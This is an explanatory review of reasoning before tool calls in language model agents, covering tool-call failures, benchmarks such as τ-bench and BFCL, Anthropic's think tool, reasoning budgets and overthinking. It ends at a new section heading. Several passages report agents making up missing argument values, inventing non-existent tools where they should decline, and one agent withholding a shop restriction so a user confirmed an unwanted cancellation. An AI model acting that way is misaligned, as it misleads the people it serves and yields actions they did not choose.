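# Structured reasoning before tool calls in language model agents

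## How language model agents call tools, and how the calls fail

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and read their results. A tool can be a database query, a web search, a booking function or a command on a computer. Each call has to name the right tool, include the right arguments and come at the right moment. Structured reasoning methods make the model write out its reasoning in a set form before it produces a call. Developers who use these methods hope that fewer calls will go wrong, and that people or software can inspect the reasoning behind a call before it runs.

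### The tools and the loop

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's Claude documentation, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model outputs a structured request, and ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result. The structured request is called a tool call or function call. The developer describes each tool in a schema, a machine-readable entry that gives the tool's name, its parameters and their types. In the format described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a schema also includes a plain description of when to use the tool, and it can mark parameters as required or restrict them to a short list of values. An argument is the value the model supplies for a parameter. The model receives the schemas in its prompt, but not the code that implements the tools.

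In this example, a user's flight, XY123, is due to land at 18:00 on 12 December 2026, and the user has a car pickup, number P-482, at 18:30. The user gives the agent these details and tells it to reschedule the pickup to half an hour after the new landing time if the flight is delayed by more than two hours, and otherwise to confirm the pickup. The agent has three tools.

| Tool | Parameters (all required) | What comes back |
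|---|---|---|
| `check_flight_status` | `flight_number` (string), `date` (string, YYYY-MM-DD) | scheduled and estimated landing times |
| `reschedule_pickup` | `pickup_id` (string), `new_time` (string, HH:MM) | confirmation or error message |
| `confirm_pickup` | `pickup_id` (string) | confirmation or error message |

A correct first call looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "check_flight_status",
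  "arguments": {
    "flight_number": "XY123",
    "date": "2026-12-12"
  }
}
```

The application reads the call, queries the airline's system and gets back a scheduled landing at 18:00 and an estimated landing at 20:25. It adds the call and the result to the conversation and sends all of it to the model again. The delay is two hours and 25 minutes, so the right second call is `reschedule_pickup` with P-482 and 20:55. After the confirmation comes back, the model replies to the user without another call, and the loop ends. In code, the loop is little more than a `while` statement that runs as long as the model's output contains a tool call.

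### How the calls go wrong

Even this small task can fail in six ways, some easier for software to catch than others. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this distinction to sort tool errors into those a program can detect by comparing the call with the list of schemas and those it can't detect that way.

| Failure | In the flight example | Does a comparison with the schemas catch it? |
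|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent calls `reschedule_pickup` to look up the current pickup time | No, if the arguments fit |
| Invented tool | It calls `get_flight_delay`, which does not exist | Yes |
| Wrong or missing argument | It gives the date as 2026-12-21, or gives no date | Only the missing date |
| Result misread or ignored | It subtracts the pickup time, 18:30, from 20:25 and gets a delay of 1 hour 55 minutes | No |
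| Wrong branch | It works out the delay correctly and then calls `confirm_pickup` | No |
| Action too early | It confirms the pickup before it has checked the flight | No |

The schemas protect against malformed calls but little else. A `confirm_pickup` call can name a real tool and carry a valid pickup number, yet be wrong only because the agent makes it too early. Other failures start outside the model. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle errors in tool use, lists connection timeouts and missing permissions, which can leave an agent retrying the same call endlessly.

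Wrong arguments cause a large share of failures. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark, and read 36 failed runs of gpt-4o, then OpenAI's best model, on the retail tasks. In 55% of these runs, the agent filled in a wrong argument or gave the user wrong information, usually after choosing the right kind of call. One user wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to find the only item that fitted. In another 25%, the agent made a wrong decision under the shop's rules. For instance, the rules allowed only one exchange call per order, but the agent exchanged one item straight away and could not then exchange the second. In the remaining 19%, the agent left part of a compound request undone. Thirty-six runs of one model is a small sample, but wrong argument values are also common in later counts.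 *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests tool calls on spoken requests. For Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio, it reports that 39.5% of errors were wrong argument values, 15.5% were wrong tools and 14.6% were arguments that broke the schema.

Small models have a different weakness, which is leaving out calls. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) breaks down models' tool selection errors. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 73% of these errors were failures to call a required tool and 22% were calls to tools that do not exist. For o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, the shares were 62% and 36%. These are shares of each model's errors, so they do not show how often it erred. Stronger models still invent tool names too. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, counted wrong tool names together with errors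 raised during execution. For most models, more of these errors went with fewer completed tasks, and the link was strongest for GPT-5. Hard tasks may produce both the errors and the failures.

A missing value is dangerous because the model may make one up instead of asking for it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, cites an experiment in which models tended to invent plausible values when requests lacked required ones. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns of the same problem in current models. Given "What's the weather?" and a tool that needs a location, Claude Sonnet may fill in New York, while the larger Claude Opus is much more likely to ask. If the user in the flight example had left out the date, an agent could fill in today's, and the call would pass any check of its format. One remedy that requires no reasoning is to follow OpenAI's advice to developers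 not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has, which here would include the pickup number.

Misread results are perhaps the most surprising failure in the table, given how capable these models are at mathematics. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five benchmarks. Some agents had collected the right data but processed it wrongly, and a third of these errors were in simple comparisons, such as whether a price was above a threshold. When the researchers gave the model only the data needed for the failed operation, it consistently got the operation right. The researchers attribute the errors to the agent's crowded context, in which instructions, earlier results and rules distract the model from the operation.

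Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs of Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Models from all three families acted prematurely, for example by guessing a database's layout when they could have looked it up. They also replaced missing items with similar ones and were misled by irrelevant data. Roig ran all three in non-thinking mode, so they did not reason at length before producing output. The findings therefore describe agents that mostly act without thinking first, and may make methods that add reasoning look more useful than they are.

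### The tests that recur

Four benchmarks supply much of the evidence on tool calls, and some of them have stopped being informative about the best models.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model produces the right call for a request. It analyses the structure of the call as code, which lets the test scale to thousands of functions (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The same paper reported that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls, so those tasks no longer distinguish them well. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, added multi-turn tasks in September 2024, and web search and memory tasks in July 2025. In this fourth version, agentic tasks carry 40% of the score and multi-turn tasks 30%, according to the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. Models can still improve on the benchmark. The best score among 56 model variants was 77.5 in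 an October 2026 listing by LLM Reference, though the listing does not include who ran the leading entries or how.

τ-bench (tau-bench) puts the agent in a conversation with a user whom another language model plays. The agent has a database, tools that read and change it, and a written policy, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the one correct state and the user has received the necessary information. Its measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

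C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt, and suits customer service badly. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate to get a measure of consistency, with 1 for an agent that gives the same outcome on every run.

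Sierra, the company that made τ-bench, has since corrected the existing tasks in τ³-bench, released in March 2026. Scores on the original and corrected tasks are not comparable, and much of the published work on agents uses the originals.

ToolBench (2023) measures the accuracy of function calls. Yao and colleagues point out that in such tests a single opening instruction contains everything the agent needs, so the tests cannot measure whether an agent would ask for missing information, such as a date.

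SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and has the agent repair the code, which takes a long run of searches, edits and commands. Hidden tests check whether the repair works. Its best-known version, the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, is no longer a useful test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons the company stopped reporting the score. Of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Every leading model OpenAI probed could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

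### Small error rates over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 95% per step, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. At 99%, those figures rise to about 90% and 60%. An improvement of four percentage points per call, which would look modest on a test of single calls, therefore cuts failures on a ten-step task from about 40% to 10%. This is the main reason to care about methods that have only a small effect on each call.

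Real steps are not independent, though, and errors tend to cluster. An agent that retrieves the wrong record will get every later step wrong, which is why Song and colleagues count only the first failure in each run. *ToolCritic* (2025), a system for detecting tool errors in dialogue, notes that premature calls often have missing arguments too. When errors cluster, more runs are free of errors than the average error rate per step would suggest, so p^n is too low. It also underestimates success when agents recover from errors, since an agent that mistypes a command, reads the error message and tries again has failed a step without failing the task. However, p itself may be too high if it was measured on isolated calls, because models get comparisons right in isolation but wrong in a crowded context.

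Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, gpt-4o succeeded about 61% of the time. If every attempt at every task had that same chance, eight in a row would succeed about 2% of the time (0.61^8). The measured rate of eight successes in a row, called pass^8, was just under 25%. The failures therefore cluster by task, with the agent solving some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. A task that fails repeatedly probably has a cause that someone can find, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to fix the agent's procedure. But this is still a poor record for a shop, because about three quarters of the tasks failed at least once in eight tries.

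### Reasoning before acting

The practice of having a model reason in writing before it answers or acts took its current form in 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples in which the steps came before the answer, and the models then wrote out their own steps for new questions. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models well below about 100 billion parameters did not benefit. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when prompted without worked steps.

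Two control experiments in that work are relevant to tool calls. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, it scored about the same as it had with no reasoning, so the extra computation alone did not explain the gain. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and only what it has already written can affect what comes next, so reasoning written after a tool call may explain the call but cannot change it.

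Chain-of-thought alone has no access to the world. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines it with actions. At each step t, an agent picks an action from a set A based on its context c_t, which is everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct expands that set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and so affects later choices. The ReAct loop repeats one thought, one action and one observation. In the flight example, the agent might write that it needs the flight's status first, make the call, read the two times, write that 2 hours 25 minutes is more than two hours, and reschedule.

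In the original experiments, the thoughts brought only small gains on question answering and fact-checking. With PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, ReAct answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same prompts without the thoughts. On Fever, a fact-checking test, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%. Chain-of-thought without tools did slightly better than ReAct on HotpotQA, at 29.4%. In a sample of failures that the researchers labelled by hand, made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain-of-thought's, and included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues attributed ReAct's higher rate of reasoning errors to its fixed alternation of thoughts and actions, which left the model less freedom in how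 it reasoned.

ReAct won by much wider margins on tasks that consist mainly of actions, though its rivals there were trained systems. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, it beat imitation and reinforcement learning methods by 34 percentage points in success rate on AlfWorld, a household text game, and by 10 points on WebShop, an online shopping test. The source of these gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reran the method on AlfWorld with altered prompts and attributed its success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task. It found that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the success, and that changes as trivial as substituting synonyms could disrupt the results. If that is right, some of the apparent reasoning in early agents was imitation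 of a similar example in the prompt.

The proposal under examination goes one step further than ReAct. An agent that calls tools directly samples from p(call | request, tools), where the request includes the conversation and any results so far. An agent that reasons first samples from

p(reasoning, call | request, tools) = p(reasoning | request, tools) × p(call | reasoning, request, tools).

When an agent writes out its reasoning before calling a tool, the reasoning can be wrong, or the call can depart from correct reasoning. Recent reasoning models already produce some reasoning before they call a tool, and OpenAI instructs developers to send the reasoning items of models such as GPT-5 back along with the tool results. For these models, the prescribed format of the reasoning remains open. It could be a fixed list of steps, a list of arguments with the origin of each, a stated delay and the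 branch that follows from it, or a full plan written before the first call (plan-then-execute).

Software can check an agent's reasoning if the agent must write it in a set form. For example, if the agent must write down a delay of 145 minutes, a limit of 120 and the branch "reschedule", a few lines of code can confirm that 145 exceeds 120 and block a mistaken call to `confirm_pickup` that no schema would catch. However, the form adds text to every call and may limit the agent's freedom, as in the ReAct experiments.

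## Free-form reasoning before a call, and how much of it helps

In free-form reasoning, the developer lets the model reason before it acts but does not prescribe what it writes. No method is easier to add, so a stricter form is worth the extra effort only if it works better. Whether free-form reasoning improves tool calls depends heavily on the model, the task and the length of the reasoning.

### The think tool

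Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) describes a simple tool that lets a model reason in the middle of a run. The tool takes one required parameter, a string named `thought`. When the model calls it, the software adds the thought to the log and does nothing else. In the flight example, the agent would read the landing times, call `think` to note that the delay is over the limit, and only then reschedule the pickup.

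In extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length before it started its response, when it had only the user's request to reason about. The think tool let it also reason in writing after tool results came back, which is when an agent has to compare times, apply rules and choose a branch.

Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, whose standard environment already included one like it. According to the text of the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass^1 (its success rate on a single attempt) rose from 0.370 to 0.570 on the airline tasks and from 0.783 to 0.812 on the retail tasks. The post's own results table has different airline figures, 0.332 and 0.584, and Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy. The relative gain is therefore either 54% or 76%. The retail figures agree. These are the table's results for one, three and five successes in a row:

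| Configuration | Airline, k=1 | k=3 | k=5 | Retail, k=1 | k=3 | k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, no extended thinking | 0.332 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.783 | 0.643 | 0.583 |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.232 | 0.160 | 0.770 | 0.623 | 0.548 |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.186 | 0.100 | 0.812 | 0.685 | 0.626 |
| Think tool and special prompt | 0.584 | 0.384 | 0.340 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

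With the special prompt, the agent became much more reliable. Its pass^5 of 0.340 is equivalent to solving 17 of the 50 airline tasks in all five attempts, compared with five tasks for the agent without the tool. Without the prompt, the tool helped on single attempts but made no difference at k=5. Anthropic wrote that the improvements held up to k=5, but on the airline tasks this is true only of the tool with the prompt. On the retail tasks, where the shop's rules are easier to follow, the tool alone kept its small lead throughout, while extended thinking did slightly worse than no reasoning.

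The special prompt contained instructions for the model to list the rules that applied to the request, check that it had all the necessary information, compare the planned action with the policy and check the tool results for errors. It also contained two worked examples, a cancellation and a booking for three passengers with two checked bags each. The second example included the number of free bags for each membership tier and the calculation of the charge for the extra ones. The prompt therefore contained parts of the airline's policy, already applied to a case much like those in the test.

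The tool alone added seven percentage points, and combining it with the prompt added another 18. No condition tested the prompt without the tool, so it is unclear how much the prompt would have helped by itself. A version that did not mention the tool might have achieved most of the gain.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success on AlfWorld to worked examples resembling the task, rather than to its reasoning. It also varied the thoughts in those examples. GPT-4 completed 23.3% of tasks with the original ReAct prompt, 43.3% when all the thoughts came at the start instead of between actions, and 36.6% when a stock phrase with no information about the task replaced them. But Claude Opus, the best model in the test with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase, so the content of the thoughts does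 seem to have mattered for that model.

Anthropic also tried the tool on SWE-bench, with a description that suggested brainstorming several fixes for a bug and picking the simplest. Across 30 samples with the tool and 144 without, it improved performance by 1.6% on average, a small but statistically significant gain. Anthropic expects no gain when a task needs only one call or several calls at once, or when it has few rules to follow.

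### A less favourable retest

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested the think tool with five models from other companies on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and on phone tasks from ToolSandbox, another benchmark with a simulated user. They made each agent use the tool before every step. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded without and with the tool.

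| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Success fell in ten of the 15 comparisons. Each setting had only three runs, so the smaller differences mean little. But four of the five models lost between four and eight points on the retail tasks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained three. The results could differ because Anthropic let the model choose when to think, whereas Li and colleagues forced models to think at every step, including steps with nothing to work out. In addition, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models, so the tool probably duplicated reasoning they do anyway.

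Li and colleagues propose another explanation, that an agent can think of something and then fail to tell the user. In one retail run, a user wanted to return some items and cancel a garden hose from a pending order, but the shop's system can cancel only whole orders. Without the think tool, GPT-4o explained this restriction, and the user decided to keep the order. With the tool, GPT-4o wrote a private note about the request, left the restriction out of its reply and asked only for the reason for the cancellation. The user then confirmed a cancellation that they would probably have refused. When the researchers took failed runs and inserted the missing information just before the user's decision, the agent's next change to the database was more often correct. A short instruction to tell users what they need for their decision also recovered much of the loss from forced thinking. This problem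 limits what private reasoning can do for customer service, but it doesn't affect an agent that works alone on code.

### Reasoning between calls in current models

Anthropic later updated its post to recommend extended thinking over a dedicated think tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved since its release. One change, interleaved thinking, lets the model reason again after every tool result.

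Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares thinking with and without interleaving on one request. A user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model thinks only once, before the first call. It gets $7,500 from a calculator and $5,200 from the database, then answers. With interleaving, it also thinks after the first result about what to look up next, and after the second about how far the revenue exceeds the average (44%). The think tool was a way to get a model to think between tool calls when it could not yet do so by itself.

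The newest Claude models automatically interleave reasoning with tool calls, and in several of them developers cannot turn the reasoning off. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 among these. The model determines how long to think and may skip thinking on a simple request. Developers can influence this with an effort setting, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as soft guidance. They can no longer compare these models with and without reasoning, so the practical choice is between more and less of it.

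Some models still let developers turn reasoning off, but doing so can cause errors in tool calls. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 without thinking occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, which software will not execute. Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking can skip a call it needs if the developer has also asked for output in JSON, the data format of the calls shown earlier. Some models also accept a setting that forces them to call a tool. The response then starts with the call and contains no thinking.

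A model that reasons between calls needs its earlier reasoning back with each tool result. Google's Gemini models return their reasoning in encrypted form, as a "thought signature". Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares this to a saved state and gives the example of an agent that checks a flight and books a taxi if there is a delay. If the developer's code drops a required signature, Gemini 3 models reject the request. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface discards the reasoning after every request. A forum thread, *Chat Completion API with reasoning Models*, quotes OpenAI's guidance that this rarely matters, except in some complex tasks with several function calls, where models do better if they keep their reasoning. Some agents may therefore reason well at each step but lose track of their earlier reasoning because of how their developers wrote the loop.

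This built-in reasoning is hard to inspect. Claude returns only a summary of its thinking or nothing, and several current models may refuse a prompt to reveal their internal reasoning in the reply. A developer who wants steps that software can check should probably ask for a separate output, such as a list of arguments, rather than a transcript of the model's thoughts.

Built-in reasoning does not make tool use reliable, either. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with and without thinking on 200 tasks that combine tool use with an average of seven kinds of constraint, such as a maximum number of calls or a required order. No model in either mode completed more than 20% of the tasks while obeying every constraint. The models broke constraints in more than half of cases and were poor at correcting themselves, even after detailed feedback on what they had broken.

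*ToolSearcher* (2026) found that thinking can make models worse at choosing the right tools from a large collection. It scored their choices by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model picks unneeded tools or misses needed ones. With thinking on, F1 fell from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.461 to 0.268 for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. *ToolSearcher* suggests that the models read too much into the request and searched for unneeded tools. These models weren't trained for this kind of search, so the result is weak evidence about agents that are.

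### Short and long reasoning before a single call

The most detailed measurements of how the amount of reasoning affects a call come from small models. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Each task had a request and two to four candidate functions, and the model had to choose one and fill in its arguments. Qi set reasoning budgets of 0, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. With a budget of zero, Qi prompted the model to answer at once. With the other budgets, Qi prompted it to think step by step within the budget, cut the reasoning off when the budget ran out, and added a line asking for the function call.

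Accuracy rose from 44% with no reasoning to 64% with 32 tokens, about two short sentences, then fell to 25% with 256 tokens. Qi sorted every wrong answer by type. The breakdown, in percentages of all 200 tasks, explains most of this pattern.

| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Right function, wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
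| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 |

Brief reasoning helped almost entirely by improving the choice of function. The model chose the right function in 63.5% of tasks with no reasoning and in 96% with 32 tokens of reasoning. A typical short trace names the method the task needs, such as Heron's formula for the area of a triangle, and the model then calls the matching function. The arguments did not improve. Among calls to the right function, 69% had correct arguments with no reasoning and 67% with 32 tokens. Reasoning for 256 tokens lowered this share to 48% and also made the choice of function worse.

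Thirty-two tokens of reasoning corrected 60 wrong answers but also made 20 right answers wrong. Accuracy would be 74% if a developer could predict which tasks would benefit and have the model reason only on those. Qi tried to predict this from how uncertain the model was about the function before it reasoned, but found no rule that beat reasoning briefly every time. Of the 167 tasks that the model solved with at least one of the six budgets, 88.6% needed no more than 32 tokens. A finer search put the best budget at 8 to 16 tokens, though the paper gives two different accuracies for 16 tokens, 69.0% and 71.5%.

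Qi repeated the experiment on two larger models, with these accuracies:

| Model | 0 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 82.5% | 78.5% | 36.0% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B, from Microsoft) | 29.5% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 57.5% |

All three models did best with 32 tokens of reasoning among the six budgets, which is good evidence that a little reasoning helps small models choose a function. The sizes of the gains are less reliable, because the scores without reasoning are odd. The 7B model did worse than the 1.5B model from the same family, and Phi-3-mini did worse than both, although larger models normally do better on such simple tasks. The instruction to respond immediately may have held the larger models back, in which case part of the apparent gain from reasoning is due to a bad prompt in the no-reasoning condition.

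In one weather task, the model chose the right function after 32 tokens of reasoning but called `photosynthesis.process` after 256. The set-up may also be partly responsible for this collapse at long budgets. Both Qwen models used every token of every budget in all 200 tasks. Qi concludes that they had no natural stopping point for the cut-off to push them past, and that the reasoning itself got worse, but an effect of the set-up seems at least as likely.

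When a model picks a biology function for a weather task, it seems more likely to have finished the task and started on another than to have thought too much about the weather. Phi-3-mini's results are consistent with this, since it stopped by itself in 68% of tasks at the 256-token budget and lost much less accuracy.

Qi then turned the finding into a two-line form that the model fills in before the call. For the first call in the flight example, it would look like this:

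```
Function: check_flight_status
Key args: flight_number=XY123, date=2026-12-12
```

In Function-Routing, the prompt ends at "Function:", so the model first writes a function name. This form takes at most 30 tokens and needs no training. It matched the accuracy of 32 tokens of free-form reasoning, with 64.0% on the 1.5B model and 83.0% on the 7B model, and none of its final calls named an invented function. Free-form reasoning with 16 tokens was more accurate on both models, at 71.5% and 84.5%, but Function-Routing spares developers the search for the best token budget.

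Constrained decoding is another way to rule out invented functions. In Qi's version, the model reasons freely, the software inserts the candidate function name to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the model fills in the arguments. With 32 tokens of reasoning, the 7B model scored 63.5% this way, compared with 83.0% for the two-line form. The constrained model chose the right function every time, and all its failures were in the arguments. Free-form reasoning without the constraint scored 82.5%, so the constraint caused the lower score, and the gap is not evidence for structured reasoning.

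Qi attributes the harm to inserting the name as ready-made text. But a model's predictions depend on the preceding tokens, whether or not the model generated them, so a likelier cause is that the inserted text was split into unusual tokens or put the model into an unfamiliar format. Some of the failed outputs were malformed or drifted into a new prompt. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against this implementation than against constrained decoding in general. On the 1.5B model with 256 tokens of reasoning, the same constraint raised accuracy from 25% to 58%.

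These results don't establish a reasoning budget for frontier models, because Qi tested no model trained in long reasoning and no task with more than one call. Current reasoning models also end their own reasoning, rather than being cut off mid-sentence and made to answer. The finding that may carry over is that a few words of reasoning are enough to settle which function to call but do little for its arguments.

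### Deciding whether to call at all

An agent also has to decide whether it needs a tool, and written reasoning is an obvious way to decide. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark in which only some tasks need a tool. For instance, a model can multiply 235 by 48 unaided, but not two numbers in the trillions. They tested six Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. By default, the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

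Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped only partly. When told to use tools sparingly, Qwen3-14B lost 14.9 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks for each call per task it gave up. Reasoning first cut this loss to 6.6 points. On hard tasks, the loss with reasoning was still 34.7 points, because the reasoning also led the model to skip calls it needed. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, because these models wrote that they would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

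The models nevertheless contained information about whether a task needed a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes from the prompt before it writes anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier scored the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then used the classifier to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The best prompt with similar accuracy removed 4.2% of calls.

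The title's claim that agents "already know" is somewhat overstated. A classifier can find a pattern in the hidden state that the model never uses, and the pattern may partly reflect simple features of the prompt, such as the size of the numbers. The classifier still worked within each level of difficulty, which makes the second concern less serious. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so only people who run open models can use it.

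*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a frontier model, GPT-5.5, and six open models without a tool, with a compulsory tool and with a free choice. On a task of describing people and things, with web search as the tool, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 when it chose for itself. A perfect chooser would have scored 0.94 while searching on 39% of items, not much more than GPT-5.5's 32%. So the model searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong items. The perfect score is somewhat inflated because it takes the better of two noisy results for each item.

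Mistral Small 3.1 never searched, and Llama 3.2 3B always did. Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hidden states of the six open models. These classifiers generally predicted whether a model needed help better than the model's own report did, but they could not reliably predict whether the search would help. That depends on what the search engine returns, so reasoning before the call can't settle it either.

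### Invented tools and overthinking

Training a model to reason can make it more likely to call tools that do not exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required a specific tool, out of 296 in total, and then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. In both tests, the model should say that the request is impossible. A language model judged whether the tested model instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

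In their most informative experiment, they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. One version had to reason before each call, and the other called tools directly. Both used the same data, rewards and other settings.

| Model | Invents or misuses a tool, none available | Same, irrelevant tool available | Score on the training task |
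|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model that reasoned learned the task much better but lost nearly all its ability to decline. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this loss, since the model's score on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Training on school mathematics without tools also led to more invented tools. An explicit instruction not to use tools outside the list barely helped. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered the first rate to 55.8%, but it also lowered the score on the original task to 0.34.

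Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with reinforcement learning in general. However, the model that reasoned also changed more in training, as its higher score shows. A model that has learned more strongly that calls earn rewards may call more for that reason. The prompt also encouraged calls, since in the test with an irrelevant tool it told reasoning models to think and then make a function call. Turning a finished model's thinking mode on and off is a cleaner test, and its effects were mostly smaller. With no tools available, thinking raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B. With an irrelevant tool, it raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8% for the 8B model and from 46.6% to 50.7% for the 32B model.

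The experiments tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on single-step requests, so they do not show how often a current frontier model makes the same errors. Checking calls against the schemas would catch invented tools but not calls to real, irrelevant tools, the error that thinking worsened most in Qwen3-8B.

Reasoning can also replace calls that an agent should make. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) defines overthinking in agents as relying too much on internal reasoning at the expense of feedback from the environment. The reasoning models in that work consistently leaned towards reasoning about what a command would do instead of running it. In the flight example, an overthinking agent might reason about whether a December evening flight is likely to be late when it could check.

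*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent failed with thinking turned on. In the first, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong, and never called the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking turned off. In the second, it settled on a guess and searched for confirmation instead of the answer. In the third, it concluded that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching. All three agents would have done better to make a quick tool call first and think afterwards.

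The balance is different on hard problems. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) compared training methods on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Methods that used long reasoning without tools beat methods that used tools without long reasoning, and methods that called tools in the middle of long reasoning did best. When a model could call tools only outside its thinking, it almost stopped calling them.

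## Reasoning templates with fixed steps

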